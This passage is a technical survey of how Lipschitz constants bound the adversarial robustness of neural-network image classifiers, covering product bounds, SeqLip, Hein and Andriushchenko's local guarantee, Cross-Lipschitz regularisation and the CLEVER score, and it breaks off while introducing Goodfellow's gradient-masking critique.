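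Froese and colleagues also considered the obvious method of visiting every linear region and measuring the gradient there. A network with d inputs, ℓ weight matrices and at most n neurons per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. Under a standard assumption about how hard logic problems are, no method can do fundamentally better in general. Because the number of inputs is in the exponent, it is reasonable to measure how loose a bound is on networks with two inputs, but not on image classifiers.

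### Gaps measured against a nearly exact value

For their main test, Scaman and Virmaux drew 15,000 points from a random smooth function of two inputs and trained networks of several depths on them, with 20 neurons per layer. Because there were only two inputs, they could compute the gradient at each point of a grid over the plane and take the largest norm. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures. The last column spreads the gap evenly over the ReLU layers, assuming there is one fewer of these than the network has layers.

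| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Product bound ÷ grid search | Loss per ReLU layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 21.47 | 6.56 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.87 | 7.1 | 19 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 | 45 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 | 2.2 |

The grid search also gives only a lower bound, since a thin, steep region could lie between grid points. But that region would have to be over a thousand times steeper than anything on the grid to account for the gap in the last row, so nearly all of that gap is looseness in the product bound. Each ReLU layer loosens the bound by a fairly steady factor of around 2, and these factors multiply with depth.

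SeqLip improves the ten-layer bound by a factor of 7.8, compared with π⁹, or about 30,000, under ideal conditions. The improved bound is still 144 times the grid value. The remaining gap must come from activation patterns that no input produces and mismatches that show up only across several layers, since SeqLip accounts for neither.

Jordan and Dimakis compared the product bound with exact local Lipschitz constants for small networks, measuring changes in the maximum norm. The bound was 3.1 times the exact value for networks trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and 11 times for networks trained on artificial data. Some of the gap comes from the comparison rather than from multiplying layer norms. They had to convert a Euclidean bound to the maximum norm, which can inflate it by up to the square root of the number of inputs, and they compared a global bound with a local constant. SeqLip's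 estimate was about twice the exact value in both cases.

### Gaps measured only against a lower bound

A grid search is infeasible for image classifiers. Following the gradient of the slope to find steeper inputs doesn't work either, because the slope of a ReLU network is constant within each region. Scaman and Virmaux instead used simulated annealing, a random search that accepts some moves to less steep inputs at first, then fewer as it goes on.

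For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, the product bound was 4.5 × 10⁶, SeqLip gave 8.2 × 10⁵, and the steepest slope that annealing found, which is a lower bound, was 107.8. The product bound is about 42,000 times the lower bound, so it overestimates the true Lipschitz constant by at most that factor, and probably less, because Scaman and Virmaux thought the annealing values were probably too low. On the ten-layer network with two inputs, annealing found a slope of only 5.77, while the grid found 17.1 and the training points alone gave 10.04.

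If the product bound overshot by the same factor here as it did for that network (1,126), the true constant of the MNIST network would be about 4,000, or 37 times the annealing value, and a good part of the apparent gap would be real steepness. This is a rough guess. There is no strong reason to expect the same factor in both networks, but the measurements don't rule it out.

Scaman and Virmaux computed a product bound of 3.62 × 10⁷ for AlexNet, using different weights from those in the 2013 table. SeqLip lowered the bound to 5.45 × 10⁶. Scaman and Virmaux reported no lower bound for AlexNet and said it was an open question whether these values were close to the true constant or far above it.

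The SeqLip figures for MNIST and AlexNet are not strictly upper bounds. The greedy search can miss the worst pattern, and the calculation used only the 200 largest singular values of each layer to save computation. Both shortcuts can only lower the result. Jordan and Dimakis therefore list SeqLip as a heuristic, not a bound.

Zou and colleagues computed a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of the convolutional layers in their copy of AlexNet. For each of 500 random ImageNet photographs, they deleted from the weight matrices everything that the ReLUs and max-pooling switched off, then computed the spectral norm of what was left, which is the exact slope at that photograph. The largest of the 500 values was 1.44. Their analytical bound was 2.51 × 10³, about 1,700 times as large.

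The slopes for one class of photographs covered the same range as those for all 500, and images of random noise gave smaller slopes. On this basis, the paper expresses confidence that 1.44 is close to the true constant. The evidence is suggestive, but neither the photographs nor the noise images were chosen to produce steep slopes.

The largest ratio among a million random pairs of photographs was lower still, at 0.0073. Zou and colleagues say this is because the steepest direction varies from image to image and the network is steep only over very short distances.

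### How much of the gap is real steepness

In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) argue that the true Lipschitz constant is usually close to the lower bound. They trained a small classifier with two inputs and three classes. The steepest slope at any training point gave a lower bound of 136, while the product of the layer norms gave an upper bound of 389. Measuring the slope at a million points across the whole input square raised the lower bound only to 144. The network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and the training points lay close to those boundaries.

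A similar experiment on a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, used a million mixtures of the 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the steepest slopes. The slopes shifted upwards by less than a factor of 2. For the deeper ResNet-50, the product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the steepest sampled slope, and it was already around 10²⁷ before training began.

The gap of 40 orders of magnitude is much more likely to come from looseness accumulated over 50 layers than from steep places that the sampling missed. The sampling could have missed some, because blends of photographs cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Khromov and Singh are mainly interested in how a network behaves near its data, not in the global constant.

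*Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) proves that in very wide, untrained networks with random weights and no biases, the true Lipschitz constant grows, with high probability, only as the square root of the logarithm of the depth. Going from 1 hidden layer to 21 roughly doubles it, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes a common scaling of the weights, in which a layer's matrix doubles the squared length of a typical vector and the ReLUs halve it again.

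The product bound grows far faster. A large square matrix with these random weights has a spectral norm close to 2√2, so adding 20 hidden layers multiplies the bound by about (2√2)²⁰, or 10⁹. For 784 inputs and ten hidden layers, however, the theorem requires billions of neurons per layer, up to an unspecified constant. It also does not cover how training changes the weights.

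## The 2017 guarantee based on local gradients

A certified radius is a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, which the product bound far overestimates. Hein and Andriushchenko instead divided the margin by the largest gradient norm inside a ball around the input. Their theorem covers any classifier whose scores have continuous gradients. Applying it requires a proven upper bound on the gradient norm throughout the ball, which they derived for kernel classifiers and for neural networks with one hidden layer.

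### The theorem and its proof

Let c be the class predicted at x, and let g_j = f_c − f_j be the margin over a rival class j. A p-norm measures changes to the input, and the dual q-norm, with 1/p + 1/q = 1, measures gradients. The local cross-Lipschitz constant for a ball of radius R is

L_j(R) = max over ‖y − x‖_p ≤ R of ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖_q

According to the theorem, no alteration smaller than α changes the decision, where

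α = max over R > 0 of min { R, min over j ≠ c of g_j(x) / L_j(R) }

The proof has four steps.

1. **Integrate the gradient along the path.** Move from x to x + δ in a straight line. The margin at the end is g_j(x + δ) = g_j(x) + ∫₀¹ ⟨∇g_j(x + tδ), δ⟩ dt, where the angle brackets denote a dot product.
2. **Apply Hölder's inequality.** The size of a dot product ⟨a, b⟩ is at most ‖a‖_q · ‖b‖_p. The margin therefore falls by at most ‖δ‖_p times the average of ‖∇g_j‖_q along the path.
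3. **Bound the gradient over the ball.** If ‖δ‖_p is at most R, the whole path lies inside the ball, so that average is at most L_j(R). Class j catches up only if the margin falls by g_j(x), which requires ‖δ‖_p to be at least g_j(x)/L_j(R).
4. **Choose the best R.** The first three steps work for any R, and each R gives a valid guarantee, so the largest of these guarantees is valid too.

R caps the guarantee because step 3 covers only paths that stay inside the ball. A small ball tends to give a small constant but a low cap, while a large ball raises the cap and may take in steeper places. Since L_j(R) never decreases as R grows, the ratio g_j(x)/L_j(R) never increases, and the best R is where the falling ratio meets the rising cap. Hein and Andriushchenko find this point by binary search. (They describe their bound on the constant as decreasing in R, but it is the ratio that decreases.)

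The guarantee is exact for a linear classifier. Its slopes are constant, so R can be made large enough that it no longer caps the guarantee. Hölder's inequality is an equality for some direction, so a change of exactly the certified size in that direction brings the margin to zero. For example, if the margin is 2 and its gradient is (3, 4), the Euclidean distance to the boundary is 2/5, or 0.4. In the maximum norm it is 2/7, or about 0.29, and lowering both inputs by that amount reaches the boundary. If inputs must stay between 0 and 1, as pixel values do, the true distance may be larger.

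### Why a global constant describes the wrong region

Hein and Andriushchenko prefer local constants because their ideal classifier is flat around typical inputs and steep only between classes. The global constant reflects the steep parts, which may be far from any input that needs a certificate.

Suppose that a margin stays at 1 up to a distance of 1 from the input, then falls with slope 20, reaching zero at a distance of 1.05. The global constant is 20, which certifies a radius of only 0.05. In a ball of radius 1 the local constant is 0, so the certified radius is limited only by the ball's radius and equals 1. As a classifier fits the ideal more closely, its transitions get steeper and its global certificate gets worse. A global constant can therefore greatly underestimate a given classifier's robustness, though Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, later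 proved that a different classifier could certify the same finite set of points with its global constant.

### A computable bound for one hidden layer

The theorem does not provide a method for finding the maximum in L_j(R), and searching over sample points gives only a lower bound. For a network with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko instead bound the slope of every hidden unit over the whole ball.

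Leaving out biases, the score of class j is

f_j(x) = Σ_r w_jr · σ(⟨u_r, x⟩)

where u_r holds the incoming weights of hidden unit r, w_jr is its outgoing weight to class j, and σ is the activation function. The ReLU has a kink, so the experiments use a smooth substitute called softplus, σ(z) = ln(1 + e^(10z))/10. Its slope rises steadily from 0 to 1 and is 0.5 at z = 0.

Write v_r = w_cr − w_jr. The gradient of the margin at a point y is the sum of the vectors v_r · σ′(⟨u_r, y⟩) · u_r, and its squared Euclidean length is a sum over pairs of units:

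‖∇g_j(y)‖² = Σ_r Σ_m β_rm · σ′(⟨u_r, y⟩) · σ′(⟨u_m, y⟩), with β_rm = v_r · v_m · ⟨u_r, u_m⟩

Only the slopes depend on y. As y moves through a Euclidean ball of radius R, the input to unit r ranges from ⟨u_r, x⟩ − R‖u_r‖ to ⟨u_r, x⟩ + R‖u_r‖. The extremes occur when y moves straight against or along u_r. Because σ′ is an increasing function, the unit's smallest slope over the ball, s_r⁻, occurs at the lower end of this range and its largest, s_r⁺, at the upper end. A pair with positive β_rm adds most when both slopes are largest, and a pair with negative β_rm subtracts least when both are smallest. This gives

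L_j(R)² ≤ Σ over β_rm > 0 of β_rm · s_r⁺ · s_m⁺ + Σ over β_rm < 0 of β_rm · s_r⁻ · s_m⁻

At R = 0 the two slopes of each unit coincide, and the bound equals the exact length of the gradient at x. The bound loosens as the ball grows, mainly because of units that can switch on or off within the ball. A unit that stays firmly off throughout the ball adds almost nothing to this bound but contributes fully to the product bound.

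The earlier two-input classifier shows how the choice of R works. With softplus in place of its ReLUs, the margin at (−1, 1) is still almost exactly 2, and the two units have β₁₁ = β₂₂ = 9 and β₁₂ = 0.

| R | Bound on the local constant | Margin ÷ bound | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.00 | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| 0.667 | 3.00 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 3.35 | 0.596 | 0.596 |
| 2 | 4.24 | 0.471 | 0.471 |

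At R = 0.4, the cap limits the guarantee. From R = 1 onwards, the ball includes points where the first unit is active, which raises the constant. The best guarantee, 0.667, is just below the minimum distortion of 0.670.

The bound is less accurate when units depend on each other. The earlier one-input identity network can also be written as σ(x) − σ(−x). If a rival class always scores 0, the minimum distortion at x = 1 is 1. The product bound is 2 and certifies 0.5, while the local bound certifies about 0.85. The local bound falls short of 1 because it uses each unit's largest slope over the ball, although one unit's slope falls whenever the other's rises.

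### The kernel version

A kernel classifier scores an input by its similarity to each training point. Hein and Andriushchenko use the Gaussian kernel, in which similarity to a training point x_r is exp(−γ‖x − x_r‖²), and each training point has a separate weight for each class. The squared gradient of the margin is again a sum over pairs, here of training points. Each term contains a dot product and two exponentials, and simple formulas bound their values over the ball.

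The full MNIST training set has 60,000 images, so the sum has 3.6 billion terms. The bound lets every term take its worst value at a different point of the ball. Large positive and negative terms that would nearly cancel at any single point then no longer do so. Hein and Andriushchenko call this term-by-term treatment "quite pessimistic", and their averages on the MNIST test set bear that out:

| Regularisation of the kernel classifier | Test error | Average attack distance | Average guarantee |
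|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23% | 2.39 | 0.037 |
| Standard | 1.48% | 1.91 | 0.058 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 1.44% | 3.12 | 0.045 |

Hein and Andriushchenko report attack distances that are 33 to 69 times the guarantees. The classifier that best withstood the attack doesn't have the largest guarantee, so the bound is too loose to rank the three classifiers.

### Local and global guarantees compared

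For neural networks, the main comparison used one hidden layer of 1,024 softplus units, trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 in four ways: without regularisation, with dropout (switching off random units during training), with weight decay (penalising large weights), or with a new penalty called Cross-Lipschitz regularisation. For each test image, Hein and Andriushchenko divided the guarantee from a global constant by the guarantee from their local bound. The averages were:

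| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The global guarantee was always worse than the local one. The claim that local guarantees are up to eight times better comes from the lowest ratio of global to local guarantee, 0.13. For an unregularised MNIST network, the local guarantee is only about 45% better.

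Only part of this gain comes from working locally. The "global constant" in the comparison is ‖w_c − w_j‖ times the spectral norm of the hidden layer's weights, which is a product bound and may be well above the true global constant. In the example with two inputs, replacing the product bound with the exact global constant enlarged the radius by a factor of 2.2, while going from the exact global constant to the local one enlarged it by a factor of only 1.4. The published ratios don't separate the two effects.

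Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that if global bounds lose this much with one hidden layer, they must be too coarse for deep networks. A year later, Scaman and Virmaux measured a loss of about a factor of 2 per ReLU layer in the product bound, which supports this conclusion for networks trained in the ordinary way.

### Cross-Lipschitz regularisation

The guarantee grows when margins are large and the gradients of different class scores are similar. Ordinary training with the cross-entropy loss already pushes the margins up. To keep the gradients similar, Hein and Andriushchenko add a penalty, multiplied by an adjustable weight λ:

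Ω(f) = (1 / nK²) · Σ_i Σ_l Σ_m ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)‖²

Here n is the number of training points x_i, K is the number of classes, and l and m run over all classes. Adding the same function to every score changes neither the loss nor the penalty, which is sensible because it doesn't change any decision. Adding such a function would change a penalty on the steepness of each score separately.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, objected that the method needs K(K − 1)/2 gradient differences, or 45 for ten classes, and proposed penalising the K gradients themselves. But K gradients are enough for the Cross-Lipschitz penalty as well, because its double sum over classes equals 2K·Σ_l ‖∇f_l‖² − 2‖Σ_l ∇f_l‖². It follows that, apart from scaling, the two penalties differ only in that the Cross-Lipschitz version leaves out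 the part of the gradient that all classes share.

The penalty acts only at the training points, while the theorem needs a bound over a whole ball, so a small penalty does not certify robustness. One conference reviewer of Hein and Andriushchenko reported finding adversarial examples even where the gradient was small, and asked whether p-norms were a poor match for human perception. They may be, but a simpler explanation is that a network's gradient can be small at an image and large a short distance away.

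On MNIST, the penalty improved the guarantees and increased the distance an attack needed, with similar or better test error. This held with ordinary training, with data augmentation (adding varied copies of the images) and with adversarial training (adding adversarial examples). For one image of a 1, the attack needed a change of size 1.2 against the network with weight decay, 1.1 against the one with dropout and 2.6 against the Cross-Lipschitz network. Hein and Andriushchenko note that the last altered image lies between a 1 and an 8, so the network's new answer, 8, is a reasonable one.

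On CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, the penalty did well on test error and attack distance but did not significantly improve the guarantees. Hein and Andriushchenko suspected that a network with one hidden layer was too weak for the task. On a third dataset, of German traffic signs, the Cross-Lipschitz guarantees were slightly better than those for dropout and about the same as those for weight decay, but dropout had a clearly lower test error. The reviewer who had asked about small gradients called the theorem "a significant contribution" but found the experiments less informative because they used very simple models and small datasets.

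Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, later measured the penalty's effect on MNIST more clearly by certifying a Cross-Lipschitz network with a tighter method from other researchers. At a Euclidean radius of 0.3, its certified accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 83.1% for adversarial training and 33.7% for ordinary training. Two methods that train a network specifically to be certifiable reached 93.6% and 94.8%. An attack caused errors on only 2.5% of images, so the certified figure may still understate the Cross-Lipschitz network's robustness.

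### Why the method stopped at one hidden layer

In principle, the same derivation works at any depth, but the number of terms grows very quickly. In a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, the gradient is a sum with one term per unit, and its squared length is a sum over about a million pairs of terms. With a second hidden layer of the same size, the gradient has one term for every route through the two layers, which gives about a million terms and a trillion pairs. The calculation has to be repeated for each rival class and each R that the binary search tries.

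The slopes also become harder to bound. A first-layer unit's input is a weighted sum of the pixels, and there is an exact formula for its range over a ball. No such formula exists for the second layer, where the inputs are weighted sums of other units' outputs, so their ranges must be bounded. Any slack in those bounds loosens the bounds on the slopes in the next layer.

The penalty has no such restriction, because it needs only gradients at individual points. Hein and Andriushchenko applied it to a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The attack then needed changes two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout, but test accuracy was slightly worse and training took ten times as long. Jakubovitz and Giryes found smaller gains from it on other convolutional networks. The average change that the DeepFool attack needed, as a share of the image's Euclidean length, rose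 from 21% to 29% on MNIST and from 1.2% to 2.1% on CIFAR-10. Their own penalty raised it to 34% and 3.4%.

All of these figures for deep networks come from attacks. Hein and Andriushchenko could not compute any certified radius for the residual network, and they called tight lower bounds for deep networks a major open problem. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) gave proven local bounds for deeper networks. Weng and colleagues extended the theorem to ReLU networks and estimated the largest gradient from random samples.

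## The CLEVER score and how it is computed

Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee depends on the margin's largest gradient norm inside a ball, which they could bound only for networks with one hidden layer. In January 2018, Weng and colleagues proposed estimating this maximum from random samples, which works at any depth. Their estimate gives the CLEVER score, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. Like a certified radius, the score is a margin divided by a local cross-Lipschitz constant, but the constant is a statistical estimate rather than a proven upper bound.

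At the time, researchers mostly measured robustness by how much an attack had to change an input to fool the network. Weng and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on any particular attack and that could be computed for ImageNet classifiers.

No sound method gave useful results for networks of that size. Weng, Zhang and colleagues noted in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that verifying a network with a few hundred neurons could take hours for a single input, and that non-trivial lower bounds existed only for MNIST and CIFAR networks. The product bound was available for AlexNet, but it certified almost nothing.

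### Extending the theorem to ReLU networks

The 2017 theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, because their gradients jump at the kinks. Weng and colleagues first derive the certified radius from the definition of the Lipschitz constant alone, using the double cone described earlier, so gradients are needed only to compute the constant. They then prove that the steepest one-sided slope in the ball is a valid Lipschitz constant for a ReLU network. A one-sided slope is the rate of change just after leaving a point in a given direction, and it exists even at a kink.

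The proof uses the straight line between any two points in the ball. Along this line, the network's output is made up of straight pieces, and a new piece can start only where some ReLU switches on or off. The number of pieces is finite, because there are finitely many activation patterns and the line can't return to one it has left. On each piece, the output changes by at most the steepest slope times the length of the piece. The total change is therefore at most the steepest slope times the distance between the two points.

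Random points almost never land exactly on a kink, so a sampling method can use ordinary gradients.

### The algorithm and its settings

For an input x and a rival class j, the calculation in the original experiments goes as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 points at random from the ball of radius R = 5 around x.
2. At each point, compute the gradient of the margin g_j by backpropagation, and take its dual norm.
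3. Keep only the largest of the 1,024 norms.
4. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed values most probable. The distribution has an upper endpoint, which serves as the estimate of the local constant.
6. Divide g_j(x) by this estimate. The score is the result or R, whichever is smaller.

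This gives a targeted score for one rival class. The untargeted score is the smallest targeted score over all rival classes. Weng and colleagues computed untargeted scores only for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. For ImageNet, an untargeted score would require computing 999 targeted scores per image.

A targeted score at these settings uses 512,000 gradients. On one graphics card, a batch took 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50 and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, so 500 batches would take about 42 and 74 minutes. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score, and for ResNet-50 these would take about four and eight minutes.

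### Why the method fits a distribution

Simply using the largest sampled gradient norm tends to underestimate the constant and make the radius too large, because random points rarely hit the steepest place in the ball. Extreme value theory provides an estimate of how far the true maximum lies above the sampled ones. Hydrologists use it similarly to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a shorter record of yearly maxima.

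The central result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. Averages of many independent random numbers tend to follow a bell curve, whatever distribution the numbers come from. The theorem is a counterpart for maxima. If the maxima of ever larger batches settle into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Two of them, the Gumbel and Fréchet families, have no upper limit. The third, the reverse Weibull family, does. Gradient norms in the ball can't exceed the local constant, so Weng and colleagues chose the third. The probability that a batch maximum is at most y is then

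G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a

where a is the endpoint, b sets the spread and c sets how quickly the maxima thin out near the endpoint.

Suppose the true local constant is 3, and a random gradient norm falls within t of it with probability t¹⁰, for t up to 1. Most batches of 1,024 then have a maximum near 2.5, and the largest of all 512,000 norms is typically about 2.73. With a margin of 2, using the largest sampled norm would give a radius of 0.73, which is larger than the correct value of 0.667. The batch maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution with a = 3, b = 0.5 and c = 10 almost exactly, so a perfect fit would recover the true constant even though no sample came near it.

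The theorem doesn't guarantee that batches of 1,024 are large enough, or that the distribution of a given network's maxima converges at all. Weng and colleagues therefore checked each fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. They counted a fit as good unless the test rejected it at the 5% level. For ten of their eleven networks, at least 98% of the fits passed for every norm and type of rival class. For the other, an MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, the pass rate ranged from 93.3% to 98.2%.

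"Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks: An Extreme Value Theory Approach" concludes that the fitted endpoint is a good estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The goodness-of-fit test supports this only indirectly, because every sampled gradient norm lies at or below the true constant, and two curves can agree closely over the sampled range but have different endpoints.

### Scores compared with attack distances

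The experiments covered four networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and three for ImageNet. Weng and colleagues used 500 test images for each MNIST and CIFAR-10 network and 100 for each ImageNet network, and skipped misclassified images. For each image they chose three target classes: the runner-up, a random class and the class with the lowest predicted probability.

"Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks: An Extreme Value Theory Approach" compares CLEVER scores with the sizes of the changes found by two attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for a small change that makes the network output a chosen class. The iterative fast gradient sign method repeatedly moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, whichever helps the attack. Both attacks succeeded on every image, so a valid lower bound for an image can't exceed the size of the change either attack found.

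These are some of the average Euclidean distances for the Carlini–Wagner attack, with the average CLEVER scores for the same images. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks here are ordinary seven-layer convolutional networks.

| Network | Attack, random rival | Score, random rival | Attack, runner-up | Score, runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.005 | 1.227 | 1.504 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.372 | 0.146 | 0.188 | 0.123 |
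| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 0.190 | 0.144 |

The scores in this table are between 39% and 82% of the attack distances, which would be very tight for networks of this size if the scores were certified radii. The gap between the scores and the attack distances is wider in the maximum norm. For ResNet-50, the average scores are 0.002 for random rival classes and 0.001 for runner-up classes, while the distances for the gradient sign attack are 0.012 and 0.010.

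The authors' code repository, *CLEVER* by huanzhang12, includes an example that uses a version of ResNet-50 and one photograph of a bustard. The Euclidean scores are 0.132 for the runner-up class (ptarmigan), 0.612 for a random class (pay-phone) and 0.644 for the least likely class (chickadee). The Carlini–Wagner attack needed distortions of 0.160, 0.820 and 0.853, so for this image the scores correctly rank the three targets by difficulty. According to the repository, scores vary slightly from run to run because the sample points are random.

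Weng and colleagues took the small Euclidean gaps as a sign that the Carlini–Wagner attack is nearly optimal, and suggested that a large gap may mean a stronger, undiscovered attack exists. A large gap can also arise when the attack is already optimal, because the formula assumes that the margin falls at its steepest possible rate all the way to the boundary. Even the exact local constant therefore usually gives a radius below the minimum distortion.

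CLEVER's developers compared it with a 1996 method by Wood and Zhang, which also uses extreme value theory but samples slopes between pairs of points. That method's average scores for the small networks were far too large, reaching 52 in one case where the attack needed a perturbation of only 2.3, because a random pair of points in hundreds of dimensions rarely lines up with the steepest direction. A gradient norm measures the slope in the steepest direction at a given point, so CLEVER only has to search for the point where that slope is greatest.

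### Where the scores are too high

In some cases, the average score is larger than the average distance at which the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on the same images:

| Network | Rival | Attack distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Random | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Runner-up | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 1.128 | 1.383 |
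| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |

A bounded ReLU stops rising once its input passes a fixed ceiling. In 2017, Valentina Zantedeschi and colleagues proposed replacing ordinary ReLUs with bounded ones as a defence against adversarial examples. When the average CLEVER score exceeds the average attack distance, the score must exceed the attack distance for at least one image. For that image, the attack has found an adversarial example inside the supposedly safe radius. The theorem rules this out if the radius is computed with the true local Lipschitz constant, so the estimated constant must be too small.

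One or two unusual images can't account for this. Scores are capped at 5, so no image can contribute an excess of more than 5. For the bounded-ReLU network and the least likely class, the average excess is 0.963, so the score was too high for at least 19% of the images, and probably for more.

Weng and colleagues say only that the score is smaller than the attack distances "in most cases", and do not discuss the bounded-ReLU averages as exceptions. In an appendix, they note that the bounded-ReLU network's score, unlike most of the others, changed with the number of batches, and they recommend more samples. But the scores in their table already used 500 batches, the most they tried. More samples might have lowered the scores, but Weng and colleagues don't show that they would have brought them below the attack distances.

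A poor fit isn't the whole explanation either. Both networks with one hidden layer passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for every image, yet the CIFAR-10 network's average score for the runner-up class is more than twice the attack distance. The MNIST network's scores barely change with the target class. They are 1.41, 1.43 and 1.38 for the least likely, random and runner-up classes, while the attack distance falls from 2.58 to 1.83 to 1.13.

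The errors also affect the paper's conclusions about defences. According to its abstract, networks defended with bounded ReLUs or defensive distillation "indeed achieve better CLEVER scores". For MNIST, bounded ReLUs raised the average targeted Euclidean scores by 60% to 163% over the ordinary convolutional network. But the Carlini–Wagner attack needed slightly smaller changes than before for all three types of rival class, so the higher scores are not good evidence that the defence worked. The scores may have risen because a bounded ReLU is flat above its ceiling as well as below zero, so random points may often land where the gradient is small. In 2018, Ian Goodfellow raised a related objection to the score, about networks with misleading gradients.

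The scores and the attack distances both rose modestly with defensive distillation on MNIST. Both fell with bounded ReLUs on CIFAR-10, and Weng and colleagues concluded that bounded ReLUs were an ineffective defence there.

Weng and colleagues also count individual failures on the ImageNet networks. With Inception-v3, the score exceeded the Carlini–Wagner distance for 25% of images with the least likely rival, 23% with a random rival and 15% with the runner-up. They note that the excess was fairly small. With ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the score exceeded the distance for at most 4% of images. These percentages are minimum failure rates, because a score below the attack distance may still be above the minimum distortion.

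The average untargeted scores were all below the attack distances. For the bounded-ReLU MNIST network, the untargeted Euclidean score was 0.833 and the attack distance was 1.337. Taking the smallest of nine scores lowers the result, which may hide overestimates for particular classes.

### A second-order version

*On Extensions of CLEVER* adds a version for networks with smooth activation functions. It uses the exact gradient norm at the input, b, and the largest curvature in the ball, a. Here curvature means the norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which limits how fast the gradient can change. Within distance r of the input, the margin γ can fall by at most br + ar²/2. Setting this equal to γ and solving for r gives

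radius = (−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a

again with a cap at R. This is a proven guarantee if a is a true upper bound, but the method estimates a from random points, just as the first version estimates the gradient.

On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the two versions gave similar averages. For runner-up classes, the first-order score was 0.024, the second-order score 0.026 and the Carlini–Wagner distance 0.101. The second-order score was larger for 82% of images with runner-up classes but only 24% with random classes, so neither version is consistently better.

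### What people use the score for

The repository presents the score as a rough guide to the size of the smallest adversarial change, with higher scores indicating a more robust network. It includes 18 ready-made ImageNet models for comparison. According to a talk abstract on O'Reilly's conference site, CLEVER "effectively estimates a certified attack lower bound". This wording obscures the fact that an estimate of a certified bound is not itself certified.

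The score also became part of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library for attacking, defending and evaluating machine-learning models. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues list it among the library's robustness metrics in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018). IBM started the project and later donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI branch, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page.

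The current documentation for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics* module still includes targeted and untargeted versions of CLEVER. Users choose the number of batches, the batch size, the radius and one of three norms. By default, the software creates a pool of random points ten times the batch size. If every batch comes from that pool, a run with the original settings would use at most 10,240 different points, compared with 512,000 in the original method. The same module also has a verification method for decision trees, which is a real certifier, while CLEVER only gives an estimate.

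*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses much lighter sampling, with only 100 points per image in a ball of radius 0.1, to compare a new robustness measure with CLEVER on four image classifiers. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, adapt the idea to predict how much computing an attack will need to hide pedestrians from an object detector. They replace the random sampling with the gradient and curvature at the image itself, and they state that the resulting score is not a certified radius. Giving harder images more attack steps raised the success rate by up to 5.78% on a set of driving scenes.

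Other papers describe CLEVER as a certificate. *RDI* (2025) lists it among methods that provide "provable lower bounds". Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, include it under certified robustness metrics, but the score they call CLEVER is the average distance between 100 samples of the same class. That calculation doesn't use the classifier, so a neural network and a random forest would get the same score.

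## Why sampled gradients do not prove robustness

A CLEVER score is a margin divided by an estimated Lipschitz constant, so the score is too high whenever the estimate is too low. In April 2018, three months after the method appeared, *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed how to build a fragile network that would get the highest possible score. The construction uses gradient masking, which makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker without removing its adversarial examples. Attacks that follow the gradient can then fail, and Goodfellow argues that CLEVER fails for the same reason.

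### A staircase in front of the network

Take an ordinary undefended network g and round each pixel value before the network receives it, using

h(x) = ceil(cx) / c

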